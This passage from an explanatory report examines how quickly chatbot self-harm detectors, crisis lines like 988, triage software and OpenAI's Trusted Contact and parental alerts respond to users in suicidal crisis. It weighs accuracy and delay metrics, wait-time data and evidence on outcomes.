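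The 0.85 understates how well Sword Health's detector avoids false alarms for self-harm, because all of its false alarms in safe conversations concerned harm to others. But there were only 136 safe conversations, and zero false alarms for self-harm among 136 is still consistent with a true rate of about 2%. The table shows how much the results differ between a rate of 2% and one of 0.2%. To measure a specificity of 0.998 with any confidence, researchers would need thousands of safe conversations, since they would expect only ten false alarms in 5,000.

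The more messages a detector reads from one person, the more likely it is to flag that person wrongly at least once, so a company can't apply its accuracy on one message to a week of chatting. In the Sword Health test, the detector correctly left 96% of safe messages unflagged. If its errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 98% chance of at least one false flag. The true figure would be lower because real errors cluster in certain people, such as those who repeatedly make dark jokes.

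How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If the chatbot only asks whether the person is safe, a hundred unnecessary questions for every real case may be acceptable, though users might come to ignore them. It would be unacceptable to send the police to a hundred homes unnecessarily for every real case. Even among the flags counted as correct, a human reviewer would have to work out which cases are urgent.

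### How do researchers score a late flag?

Most accuracy measures give full credit for a correct flag however late it comes. In *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language use* (2016), Losada and Crestani proposed a measure that also penalizes delay, now known as the early risk detection error (ERDE). It is a standard score at eRisk, a yearly competition in which software reads Reddit users' posts in order. After each new post or discussion thread, the software either raises an alarm about the user or waits for more. Recent contests have focused on detecting depression, which develops more slowly than a suicidal crisis.

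ERDE gives every user a cost between 0 and 1 and takes the average, so lower is better. Missing a depressed user costs 1. A false alarm costs much less, 0.1296 in the version used by Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*. A correct alarm after *k* posts or threads costs

1 − 1/(1 + e^(*k* − 50)),

in the common version called ERDE50. This works almost like a deadline. An alarm after 40 posts costs practically nothing, one after 50 costs 0.5, and one after 60 costs practically the same as a miss.

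The organizers of eRisk have criticized the measure for this sudden jump and because its values are hard to interpret. In Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, they also report a latency-weighted F1, based on a proposal by Sadeque and colleagues. Each correct alarm gets a penalty that grows gradually with the delay:

penalty(*k*) = −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−0.0078(*k* − 1))).

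The penalty is 0 for an alarm after the first post and reaches 0.5 at about the 142nd. The organizers take the median penalty over all correct alarms, subtract it from 1 to get a "speed", and multiply F1 by that speed.

In a hypothetical group of ten users, four are depressed. The software flags three of them, after 4, 8 and 60 posts. It misses the fourth and wrongly flags one healthy user.

- For ERDE50, the early alarms cost almost nothing, the late one costs about 1, the miss costs 1 and the false alarm 0.13. The total is 2.13, and the average over ten users is 0.21.
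- For latency-weighted F1, precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. The median delay is 8 posts, with a penalty of 0.027. The speed is 0.973 and the final score is 0.73.

If the slowest alarm had come after 600 posts instead of 60, neither score would change, because ERDE50 already counts the 60-post alarm as a miss and the median does not depend on how long the worst delay is. A safeguard for suicidal crises could therefore score well on either measure and still be dangerously slow for a large minority of the people who need it.

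The best teams at eRisk combine good accuracy with short delays.

| Team and year | Precision | F1 | Median delay (threads) | Speed | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, 2025 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| HUGETIME, 2026 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| UNED-GELP, 2026 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| erisk-cedri, 2026 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Capy-team, 2025 (one of five attempts) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

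The last row shows how a system scores if it flags essentially everyone. It has perfect speed and catches every depressed user, but only 11% of its alarms are correct, because only 11% of the users in the test were depressed. ERDE50 hardly distinguishes this system from one that misses nearly every depressed user. In 2025, flagging everyone scored 0.10, and a system that caught only 1% of the depressed users scored 0.11.

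A median delay of eight threads is about a month. According to Parapar and colleagues, the depressed users in the 2025 test took part in about 398 threads over roughly 1,695 days, or one every four days or so. A delay of a month would be useful in a crisis that builds up over months, as Adam Raine's did, but the result doesn't show whether the same software could react within an evening.

Both measures also measure delay from the user's first post. That makes sense if the person is depressed throughout, but a suicidal crisis can begin after months of harmless chat. Even if a detector had flagged Raine's first known disclosure instantly, the flag would probably have counted as a miss under ERDE50, because the disclosure came long after the fiftieth message.

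*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in another competition, MentalRiskES. All the users were already at some risk, so the software had to recognize when someone crossed a critical threshold. The paper suggests giving each user a separate deadline based on their behavior. For suicidal crises, the simplest remedy is to have clinicians mark the first sign of danger and count from there, as Areias and colleagues did.

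### Does it help to wait for more evidence?

In principle, waiting can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a harmless message has a 5% chance of looking dangerous. If the software raises a flag only after three alarming messages in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance that three given harmless messages will trigger it falls to about 1 in 8,000. But the software then has to wait for at least two more messages after the first alarming one, which takes more than five minutes at Joan's pace.

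Chiu built this kind of delay into a depression detector for eRisk 2026. It raised an alarm only after confident predictions of depression in three consecutive rounds, with each round adding one Reddit thread. In a validation set of 179 users, 20 of them depressed, the rule reduced false alarms from 17 to 16 and moved the median alarm from round 5 to round 6. Chiu concludes that the rule reduces false alarms, but a difference of one user is weak evidence.

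The likely reason is that the errors were not independent. Waiting removes a false alarm caused by one bad day, but every version of the system scored nine healthy users as depressed because these users wrote with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. Their later posts had the same style, so waiting a few more rounds wouldn't have cleared them. Three depressed users also had scores that stayed low for hundreds of rounds.

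Another version required very high confidence to raise an alarm in the first 20 rounds, then gradually lowered that threshold. It raised 13 false alarms instead of 16 or 17, but its median alarm came at round 14 instead of round 6, and it missed two of the 20 depressed users.

Giving the software more of the surrounding conversation seems to have worked better than making it wait. On the official test, Chiu entered two versions that differed only in whether the software also read what other people wrote in each thread. The extra context raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80 without changing the median delay of eight rounds. The version that waited longer reached 0.77, with a median delay of 14 rounds.

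Some delay is unavoidable, however. According to CLEF, the conference that hosts eRisk, a message may be informative only when read with the messages before or after it. When the meaning depends on a later message, software that only reads the conversation must wait for that message.

### Could the chatbot find out sooner by asking?

Unlike the Reddit software, a chatbot can ask the person what they meant. The answer to one direct question about suicidal thoughts could provide more evidence than several further ambiguous remarks, and asking takes only one exchange. This is why, under Sword Health's protocol, the chatbot is supposed to ask for clarification when a signal is unclear.

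Chatbots haven't always asked users about suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined this while validating VERA-MH, an automated safety test. The study simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between invented users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. A language model then judged whether each chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and kept within the proper limits of an AI. In half of the conversations, the model gave the chatbot the worst rating for failing to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

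The study mainly tested whether such automatic ratings can be trusted. Three clinicians rated each conversation independently. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automatic judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The judge therefore matches the clinicians' view fairly well on average, but it is less reliable for the most serious failures. Depending on the model used as judge, it detected between 77% and 85% of the behavior that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

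The clinicians also sometimes disagreed sharply, and their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. They all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

VERA-MH rates the quality of a chatbot's replies over a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how many turns the chatbot took to notice the danger. The simulated users also had trouble being evasive as intended. The researchers told each one how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression matched that instruction in only 36.5% of ratings. This makes the test weaker for people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, the hardest cases to detect.

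Newer chatbots may ask about self-harm more readily. In the MIRROR-Eval example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did so immediately after a remark like Joan's. If Joan's chatbot had asked at 9:30 and she had answered truthfully in her next message, the software could have flagged the conversation at about 9:33 instead of 9:38.

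## How quickly do crisis lines and emergency services respond, and do they help?

When Joan's chatbot gave her a crisis line number at 9:38, she read it but did not call. If she had called 988, a counselor would probably have answered in about half a minute, though she might have waited nine minutes if she had texted instead.

Those waits are averages for September 2025 from *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent centers whose counselors answer calls, texts and web chats around the clock. A federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), oversees it.

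| September 2025 | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Share answered | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| Disconnected before an answer | 48,073 | 6,399 | 21,344 |
| Average wait | 34 seconds | 9 minutes 8 seconds | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| Average conversation | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

In total, about 76,000 contacts that month ended before a counselor answered, or some 2,500 a day.

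Demand has grown since then. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that 988's volume as of March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Chatbots that refer users to 988 could add to this demand. Another 30,000 people a week would raise volume by about a fifth from the September 2025 level.

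### Why are texts so much slower than calls?

A text conversation takes nearly four times as long as a call, partly because people pause between messages, so counselors become free less often. Some counselors handle several conversations at once, which helps. Some states don't staff their text and chat services around the clock, so national backup centers have to answer their messages the rest of the time.

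Text waits also vary widely. According to GAO, the monthly average was 52 seconds in March 2024 and 12 minutes 47 seconds that June. Between May and June, the number of texts rose by 42%, while the average wait more than tripled. Once every counselor is busy, each new texter must wait for a conversation to end, so a moderate rise in demand can make the wait much longer. SAMHSA officials attributed the rise in texts mainly to outside advertising campaigns and improvements that made the text and chat services easier to use.

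Average call waits stayed between 31 and 39 seconds throughout the 39 months GAO studied. Calling is the faster choice for someone in immediate danger, but a person who has been typing to a chatbot may not want to speak aloud, or may have family in the next room.

The published waits leave out some of the delay. GAO starts counting when the system sends a contact to a center, after the person has chosen a service from a menu. The average also covers only answered contacts, so it excludes the wait of a person who gave up after eight minutes. A text may count as answered even if the person who sent it nine minutes earlier is no longer reading. Texters can put the phone down and still receive the reply, which may explain why so few texts count as disconnected despite the long waits.

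Unusually long waits probably don't distort the averages much. About one contact in 100,000 waited more than four hours, and one four-hour wait per 100,000 contacts adds only about 0.14 seconds to the average.

In some countries, a helpline's opening hours can delay callers more than its queue does. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of research on easily accessible services, mentions a helpline in Lebanon that operated for 18.5 hours a day. Someone whose crisis began just after it closed would have had to wait five and a half hours for it to reopen.

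### Where do people drop out?

Fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, according to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026). At September's overall answer rate of 89%, fewer than 18 of every 100 people in crisis reach a counselor. This second figure is approximate because people may contact 988 more than once, and a caller who hangs up and then gets through on the second try counts as one disconnected and one answered call.

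Callers to 988 first choose from a menu that offers the separate Veterans Crisis Line, a Spanish-language counselor or a local center. Since September 2024, the system has used a caller's approximate location to find the local center. Before that, it used the phone number, so someone who had moved but kept their old number could reach a center in another state. The system still routes texts by area code, and chats by the ZIP code that the person types into a short survey.

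If no local counselor answers a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the system sends it to a national backup center. SAMHSA chose these limits to give local centers a chance to answer without making people wait too long. But someone texting or chatting during a ten-minute crisis could spend half of it waiting for a local counselor before the backup center gets the message. In its worst month, the backup service took an average of 21 minutes 24 seconds to answer texts, including the local wait.

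The survey before a chat already asks about thoughts of suicide, so the system could send anyone who says yes straight to whichever counselor is free, in any state. But backup counselors know less about local clinics and crisis teams. Many texters already face this problem, since backup centers handled about 54% of the texts that 988 answered in September 2025, but only 5% of the calls.

The chance of getting through also depends on where people live and what language they speak. State answer rates for calls in September 2025 ranged from 57% to 100%. The Spanish-language service answered 84% of its calls and 76% of its chats. When it is busy, it can't pass them to the backup centers, which work only in English, so its queue has no time limit.

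The 988 line's specialized option for young LGBTQ people closed in July 2025. It had received 69,571 contacts the month before. SAMHSA said the money had run out. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* (2026) notes that the Trump administration ended the service while use was increasing and later restored it under pressure from Congress. In December 2026, KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reported that use had recovered quickly. The closure may have contributed to the long waits of September 2025, because the option's own centers had answered about 24,000 texts and chats in June. SAMHSA officials instead attributed the waits that summer to more texts and longer conversations.

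### Can software put the most urgent messages first?

A crisis line can help some people sooner without hiring anyone if it answers messages in order of risk rather than arrival. Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers answer texts, has done this since its launch in 2013. It began with a list of 50 words that its staff chose, mostly by instinct, as likely signs of high risk, according to its *Embracing AI to Save Lives*.

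The service later replaced the list with machine learning. A representative told Caring Magazine that the software could identify more than 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages. It labels them "code orange" and moves them to the front of the queue. This matters most during surges. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* recounts that on December 1, 2017, a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. The software flagged one person whose first message described self-harm that had already happened.

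Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) report in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* that the median wait for high-risk texters fell from eight minutes to three. The slowest quarter waited at least 35 minutes before the change and at least 11 minutes after it. That is a big improvement, but 11 minutes is still longer than the whole crisis many of the Innsbruck patients described.

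Reordering a queue doesn't reduce the total waiting time. If ten people are waiting and a counselor becomes free every two minutes, the last person waits 20 minutes. If that person is the most urgent, moving them to the front cuts their wait by 18 minutes but makes each of the other nine wait two minutes longer, which also adds up to 18 minutes. This is worthwhile if the software has picked the right person, but someone in danger whose first messages are about homework also gets pushed back. The version of the software that Swaminathan and colleagues describe caught 89% of high-risk messages, so it would have left about one in nine in the ordinary queue.

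Ranking also doesn't replace the need for staff. In 2020, the line that later became 988 could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. SAMHSA has since awarded states and territories about $506 million to build up their local centers, and by September 2025 the line was answering 77% of chats and 95% of texts.

### How did one service cut its response time from hours to minutes?

Swaminathan and colleagues built a detector for crisis messages at Cerebral, a US company that provides online mental health care to more than 200,000 patients. Patients could message their care team about appointments or medication, and some also sent messages when they were in crisis. In an internal analysis, the company found that it had been taking more than nine hours on average to respond to messages.

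The detector, called CMD-1, first selects messages that contain any of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness". A simple statistical model then estimates the probability that each of these messages indicates a crisis, based on how often phrases of one to five words appear in it. A crisis here includes suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else.

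To decide when the model should raise an alarm, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one real crisis. They settled on 20. If *p* is the probability of a crisis, ignoring the message has an expected cost of 20*p* and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when

*p* = 1/(1 + 20) = 4.8%,

so a model with accurate probabilities should flag anything above that. The model's probabilities weren't perfectly accurate, and the team used an even lower threshold of 1%.

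In October 2022, Cerebral's patients sent 102,471 messages. The filter let 9,795 through, and the published rates imply that the model flagged about 780 of those, or 25 a day. About two-thirds of the flags were correct. Across all messages, including those the filter excluded, the specificity was about 99.7%, almost as high as the strictest rate assumed earlier for a million chatbot users. Cerebral had an advantage because its users were all patients, and many were writing about practical matters. Ordinary chatbot conversations would probably contain more misleading material, such as fiction and song lyrics.

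The paper reports a sensitivity of 97.5%, but its counts of missed crises are inconsistent. One table lists 28 real crises among the messages that the filter excluded, while the error analysis mentions only four. If 28 is right, the whole system caught about 93% of crises. The true share could be lower, because the researchers counted a crisis as missed only if other staff later noticed and recorded it.

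The median time from message to review fell to 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. The software took 8 to 11 minutes to post an alert to the crisis team's messaging channel, and a specialist usually reviewed it within a minute. The software was slow mainly because it checked for new messages only once every ten minutes, so a message waited five minutes on average for the next check. Checking every minute would have cut that average wait to 30 seconds.

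Nine hours is 60 times nine minutes, so Swaminathan and colleagues overstate the improvement when they call it nearly a hundredfold. They also compare an average from before with a median from after, and a few very long waits could have raised the average. The measured time ended when a specialist marked the flag as right or wrong, rather than when someone spoke to the patient. Reaching the patient could take several more minutes or fail altogether, as in the Sona trial.

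CMD-1 is still the most useful example here for chatbot companies. Its model is primitive by current standards, but it made a large difference because it screened every message and a specialist team was ready to respond to its alerts.

### Do people feel better after contacting a crisis line?

One review includes nine studies of telephone crisis lines in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon, three of them on 988's predecessor. Suicidal distress was lower after the call in all nine. But the studies measured distress in different ways, so it is hard to combine them into one estimate of how much a call helps.

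Several studies compared the same callers before and after the conversation. People tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have felt better soon anyway. We can roughly estimate how many from Coppersmith's phone surveys. If severe suicidal intent lasts three hours on average, about 7% of people would leave that state during a 14-minute call with no help at all. If it lasts 1.2 hours, the shorter estimate, about 18% would. So if most callers improve within a quarter of an hour, natural recovery can't easily explain it.

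Recovery without help could explain much more of the improvement after a text conversation, because between 25% and 52% of people would leave the severe state on their own over 53 minutes. In either case, some people may also say they feel better just to be polite to the counselor or to end the conversation.

In newer research, SAMHSA researchers asked 437 adults who had used 988 to look back on the contact, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026). About 98% said it had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from engaging in suicidal behavior. The two-thirds who had worked with the counselor on a plan for future suicidal thoughts were more likely than the others to say that the contact had helped and had kept them from acting.

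The 88% can't apply to everyone who uses 988. At September's volume, the service answers about seven million contacts a year, so 88% would mean more than six million prevented attempts, compared with the roughly 1.2 million Americans who attempted suicide in 2020. The people who agreed to talk to researchers may have had unusually serious crises or unusually good experiences, and the interviews couldn't include anyone who died. Callers who were already calmer and more hopeful may also have found it easier to make a plan with the counselor, which could explain some of the planning result.

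A national poll from July 2026 had a less favorable but still good result. In Ipsos' *Americans overwhelmingly support 988 Lifeline funding* (2026), three-quarters of those who had contacted 988 said they received the help they needed.

### Do crisis lines prevent deaths?

The best evidence so far comes from national death records. Between July 2022, when 988 launched, and December 2024, 11% fewer Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide than expected from earlier trends, a difference of 4,372 deaths. In the ten states where calls to 988 had increased most, 18% fewer died than expected, according to PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026).

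Pew Charitable Trusts describes the 4,372 as "lives saved", which goes too far. The number is the difference between projected and actual deaths, so it is accurate only if the projection matches what would have happened without 988. Young people's suicide rates might have started falling after the pandemic anyway. The differences between states make 988 a more likely cause, but states that promoted it heavily may also have spent more on other mental health care. PolicyLab acknowledges that the data don't show causality.

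The size of the effect is plausible. People contacted 988 about 13.4 million times in that period, so if the service prevented all 4,372 deaths, it prevented one for roughly every 3,000 contacts. The effect per additional contact would have to be larger, because the older crisis line was already taking calls before July 2022 and its effect should be part of the earlier trend.

People can remain at risk of suicide after calling a crisis line. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed young callers whom a hotline in China had assessed as being at high risk. Of the 1,656 the researchers reached again, 278 (16.8%) had a suicidal act within a year of the call. The full-year rate was probably higher, since follow-up averaged only about five months. The researchers also lost touch with 344 other callers, who were more likely than those they reached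 to have reported high suicidal intent at the start of the call.

This doesn't mean the calls failed, because nobody knows how many of these young people would have harmed themselves without calling. It does suggest that a service should call back. But 988's crisis centers lack useful data on what help callers later received and how they fared, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.

The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a randomized comparison with similar people who got no call. It would be unethical to leave suicidal people unanswered for an experiment, but researchers could randomly assign extra help, such as a follow-up call the next day. They could also study services that use software to triage texters. People who score just above and just below the threshold for "high risk" are probably very similar, but those above it get an answer sooner. Comparing later suicide attempts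 in the two groups would show whether a shorter wait prevents them, which satisfaction surveys can't measure and which is the most important question for a fast safeguard.

### When does a crisis line send someone to the person?

A counselor who thinks a conversation isn't enough can contact emergency services or, in some places, a mobile crisis team of mental health workers who travel to the person. Crisis Text Line considers someone to be at imminent risk if they have suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means, and a time frame of 24 hours or less. Even then, its counselors first try to calm the situation and agree with the texter on a way to stay safe. They contact emergency services if the texter is unwilling or unable to do that.

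At 9:38, Joan met two of the four conditions, because she had suicidal thoughts and meant to act that night. A counselor would have to ask about the other two. The test works less well for people whose crises develop within minutes, who may have no plan when the counselor asks but form one soon after the conversation ends. A 24-hour time frame also groups someone who intends to act in five minutes with someone who intends to act tomorrow morning.

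Responders also need an address. To protect callers' privacy, the location data that 988 uses to route calls identifies only the caller's general area. An area code or ZIP code isn't enough to find an apartment either. If Joan refused to say where she was, the counselor would have to find out another way, which could take longer than the responders' drive to her.

Suppose she texts 988 at 9:38 and waits the average nine minutes. The counselor spends ten minutes assessing her and three more getting her address and briefing the emergency dispatcher. If responders take another ten minutes to arrive, they reach her door at 10:10. If she calls instead of texting, they still take about 24 minutes, arriving at 10:02. All of these durations except the waits for 988 are assumptions, and a rural drive could take much longer. For most of the time before responders arrive, the counselor is the only person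 helping her, so it matters that the counselor keeps her talking while they are on their way.

### Should help come without consent?

If the person agrees to a visit, sending emergency services is much like calling an ambulance for any other patient. It is more controversial when the person objects or doesn't know that anyone is coming. Crisis Text Line treats this as a last resort for people who can't or won't plan for their own safety.

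The main argument for sending emergency services despite a person's objection is that suicidal intent usually passes. Someone who objects to a visit in the evening may be glad of it by morning, but if a counselor respects the refusal and the person dies, the mistake can't be corrected.

The main argument against it is that it can frighten people away from asking for help. In the Ipsos poll, common reasons for not contacting 988 included worries about the cost and about police coming to the person's home. 988 itself is free, but police do sometimes come, as they did for the welfare check in the Sona trial.

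A visit could also increase the immediate danger if it frightens or humiliates someone who is already agitated. Even a visit that goes well may teach them to say less next time, and a safeguard depends most on what they say.

Neither argument settles the question without numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that sending responders to 1,000 people without their consent prevents ten deaths, and that ordinary contacts prevent one death per 3,000, as the death records would suggest if 988 deserved all the credit. The policy would then cause as many deaths as it prevented if those 1,000 visits deterred people from making 30,000 contacts. 988 receives more contacts than that every two days, and far more people can hear about a frightening visit than were involved in it.

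The same reasoning applies more strongly to a chatbot company, because a crisis counselor has usually talked with the person and asked about a plan before calling anyone, while a classifier has only processed some messages.

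## How do chatbot companies pass a crisis to a human being today?

The reviewer's message to Joan's sister is modeled on a real feature. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name someone the company may alert if a conversation suggests the user is in serious danger.

### How does Trusted Contact work?

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is optional. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user picks one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. ChatGPT can't alert them until they accept. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account, but the user has to supply an email address and, ideally, a phone number.

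Once the contact has accepted, an alert goes through four steps:

1. OpenAI's monitoring software picks out a conversation that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, encourages them to get in touch first and suggests ways to start that conversation.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app itself.

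The message tells the contact that the user recently discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It includes no part of the chat.

According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user is always warned before a reviewer sees the conversation or an alert goes out. The warning may prompt some people to call a friend themselves because they would rather not have a company do it. Others may close the app or remove the contact, which users can do at any time. The help page doesn't explain whether removing the contact would stop an alert that is already under review.

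The contact then has to decide what to do. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests starting gently, asking directly about suicide if the contact is worried, and offering to call a crisis line together. If the person doesn't answer, the contact can try another way to reach them or ask someone else to check on them. If the danger seems immediate, the contact should call emergency services.

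Unlike a 988 counselor, Joan's sister probably knows where Joan lives. But she doesn't know what Joan wrote. Joan told the chatbot that she had decided to end her life tonight. Her sister would learn from the alert only that suicide had come up, and would have to choose between sending a text, driving over and calling an ambulance. The company could add to the alert that the danger seems to be today, without quoting the chat, and users could agree to that much detail when they sign up.

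### What does the one-hour target cover?

OpenAI says it tries to review these notifications in under an hour. It has not published how often it succeeds or how long the average review takes. It also doesn't say when the hour begins, though the natural starting point is when the software raises the flag.

The target doesn't cover the time before the flag, when the software may be missing early signs, or anything that happens after the review. If Joan's reviewer took the full hour, the alert would go out at 10:38. If her sister again took 13 minutes to notice it and two to get through, they would speak at 10:53, 83 minutes after Joan's first remark instead of 37.

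That would be far too late for the ten-minute crises many survivors describe, but it could be in time for others. Based on the averages Coppersmith and colleagues estimated from phone surveys, between a third and two-thirds of people with severe suicidal intent at 9:38 would still have it 75 minutes later.

OpenAI states on its help page that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and warns users not to rely on it alone, because the contact may not be free to respond.

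The feature looks better suited to crises that build over weeks. Sophie Rottenberg, who had confided in ChatGPT, died before it existed. If it had existed and she had signed up, it might have alerted one of her parents or her best friend well before her last day.

### How many people have set it up?

OpenAI told NPR in September 2026 that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact, but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter, a ChatGPT user, had never come across the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague then created a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When the colleague asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

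She was using ChatGPT's voice mode, where Trusted Contact isn't available. OpenAI said it was working on adding it. It also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to users who are typing and seem to be having suicidal thoughts.

A suggestion at that moment comes late, because it helps that evening only if the contact notices the invitation and accepts it immediately. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who reviewed Rottenberg's log, found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues had run, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts asked for something very similar that they could set up in advance, while thinking clearly.

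The people who most need a contact may be the least willing to name one. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. She doubted a chatbot could talk them out of that belief, but she still saw the feature as another chance for them to get human support.

OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time staff to spend ten minutes reviewing each user who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If only one in 20 of those users had an active contact, it would still need about 250. The company describes its reviewers as a small team, which suggests that either few people at risk have signed up or the software passes on only a fraction of their conversations.

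### How do alerts to parents work?

Teenagers can't use Trusted Contact. OpenAI launched a separate system of alerts to parents in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. A parent and a teenager must first both agree to link their accounts. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parent by email, text or push notification.

In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and argued that this was better than staying silent. It didn't promise to alert parents quickly, and MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that parents could expect alerts hours after the software had flagged a conversation.

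Parents now also get alerts about disordered eating, and about accounts that OpenAI has shut down over conversations about violence. As with Trusted Contact, they don't see the chat. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that the alerts are "not real-time monitoring" and may not start until a few hours after the accounts are linked. A parent who gets worried one evening and links the accounts may therefore get no alert that night.

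Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent gets a notice but no longer receives safety alerts.

### Do the parental alerts arrive?

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, has tested the alerts twice. It had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and its head of AI programs called them a good starting point when they launched. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late.

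The second test, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), followed OpenAI's launch of a mode for teenagers in August 2026. The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four invented teenagers, one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

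Alerts did arrive in longer tests on two other accounts.

| Test | Prompts sent | Prompts that psychiatrists thought needed a crisis resource | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the teen mode | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the teen mode | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within the hour of testing on each topic |

Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, they would poorly protect a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework before a first crisis.

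But some alerts may be missing because the accounts were linked too recently. OpenAI told the testers that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and some of the new accounts had not been. Others had, so the delay can't explain every missing alert, but the assessment doesn't give the number in each group. The accounts that did produce alerts had been in testing for weeks, so they had both older links and longer histories. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, leaving it unused for a week and then sending a single explicit disclosure.

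The delays are also hard to interpret because the alerts didn't identify which conversation had triggered them. The alert that came after three days may have been a quick response to something the tester wrote on the third day. Without that information, a real parent can't tell whether the danger was ten minutes ago or yesterday.

The headline of Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the system look worse than the data do. Parents would not want 251 alerts about one child, and the two alerts sent covered both self-harm topics that can trigger one. The better evidence of failure is that no alerts were sent for new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours. Tech Times adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process.

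A teenager who gives a false age at registration would have no linked parent for OpenAI to alert. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and wrote in some of them that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen mode.

ChatGPT named a crisis line in 88% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm before the teen mode was introduced, and in 77% afterward. Across all the prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen mode isn't necessarily the cause. Encouragement to involve an adult could help a teenager with a supportive parent, but a teenager who has nobody to tell still needs the crisis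 line.

Outsiders have to run tests like these because OpenAI publishes little about the alerts. Torney and Radesky (2026), in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI could answer all three from its own records, although it would have to check a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate the failure rate.

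### Does OpenAI call the police?

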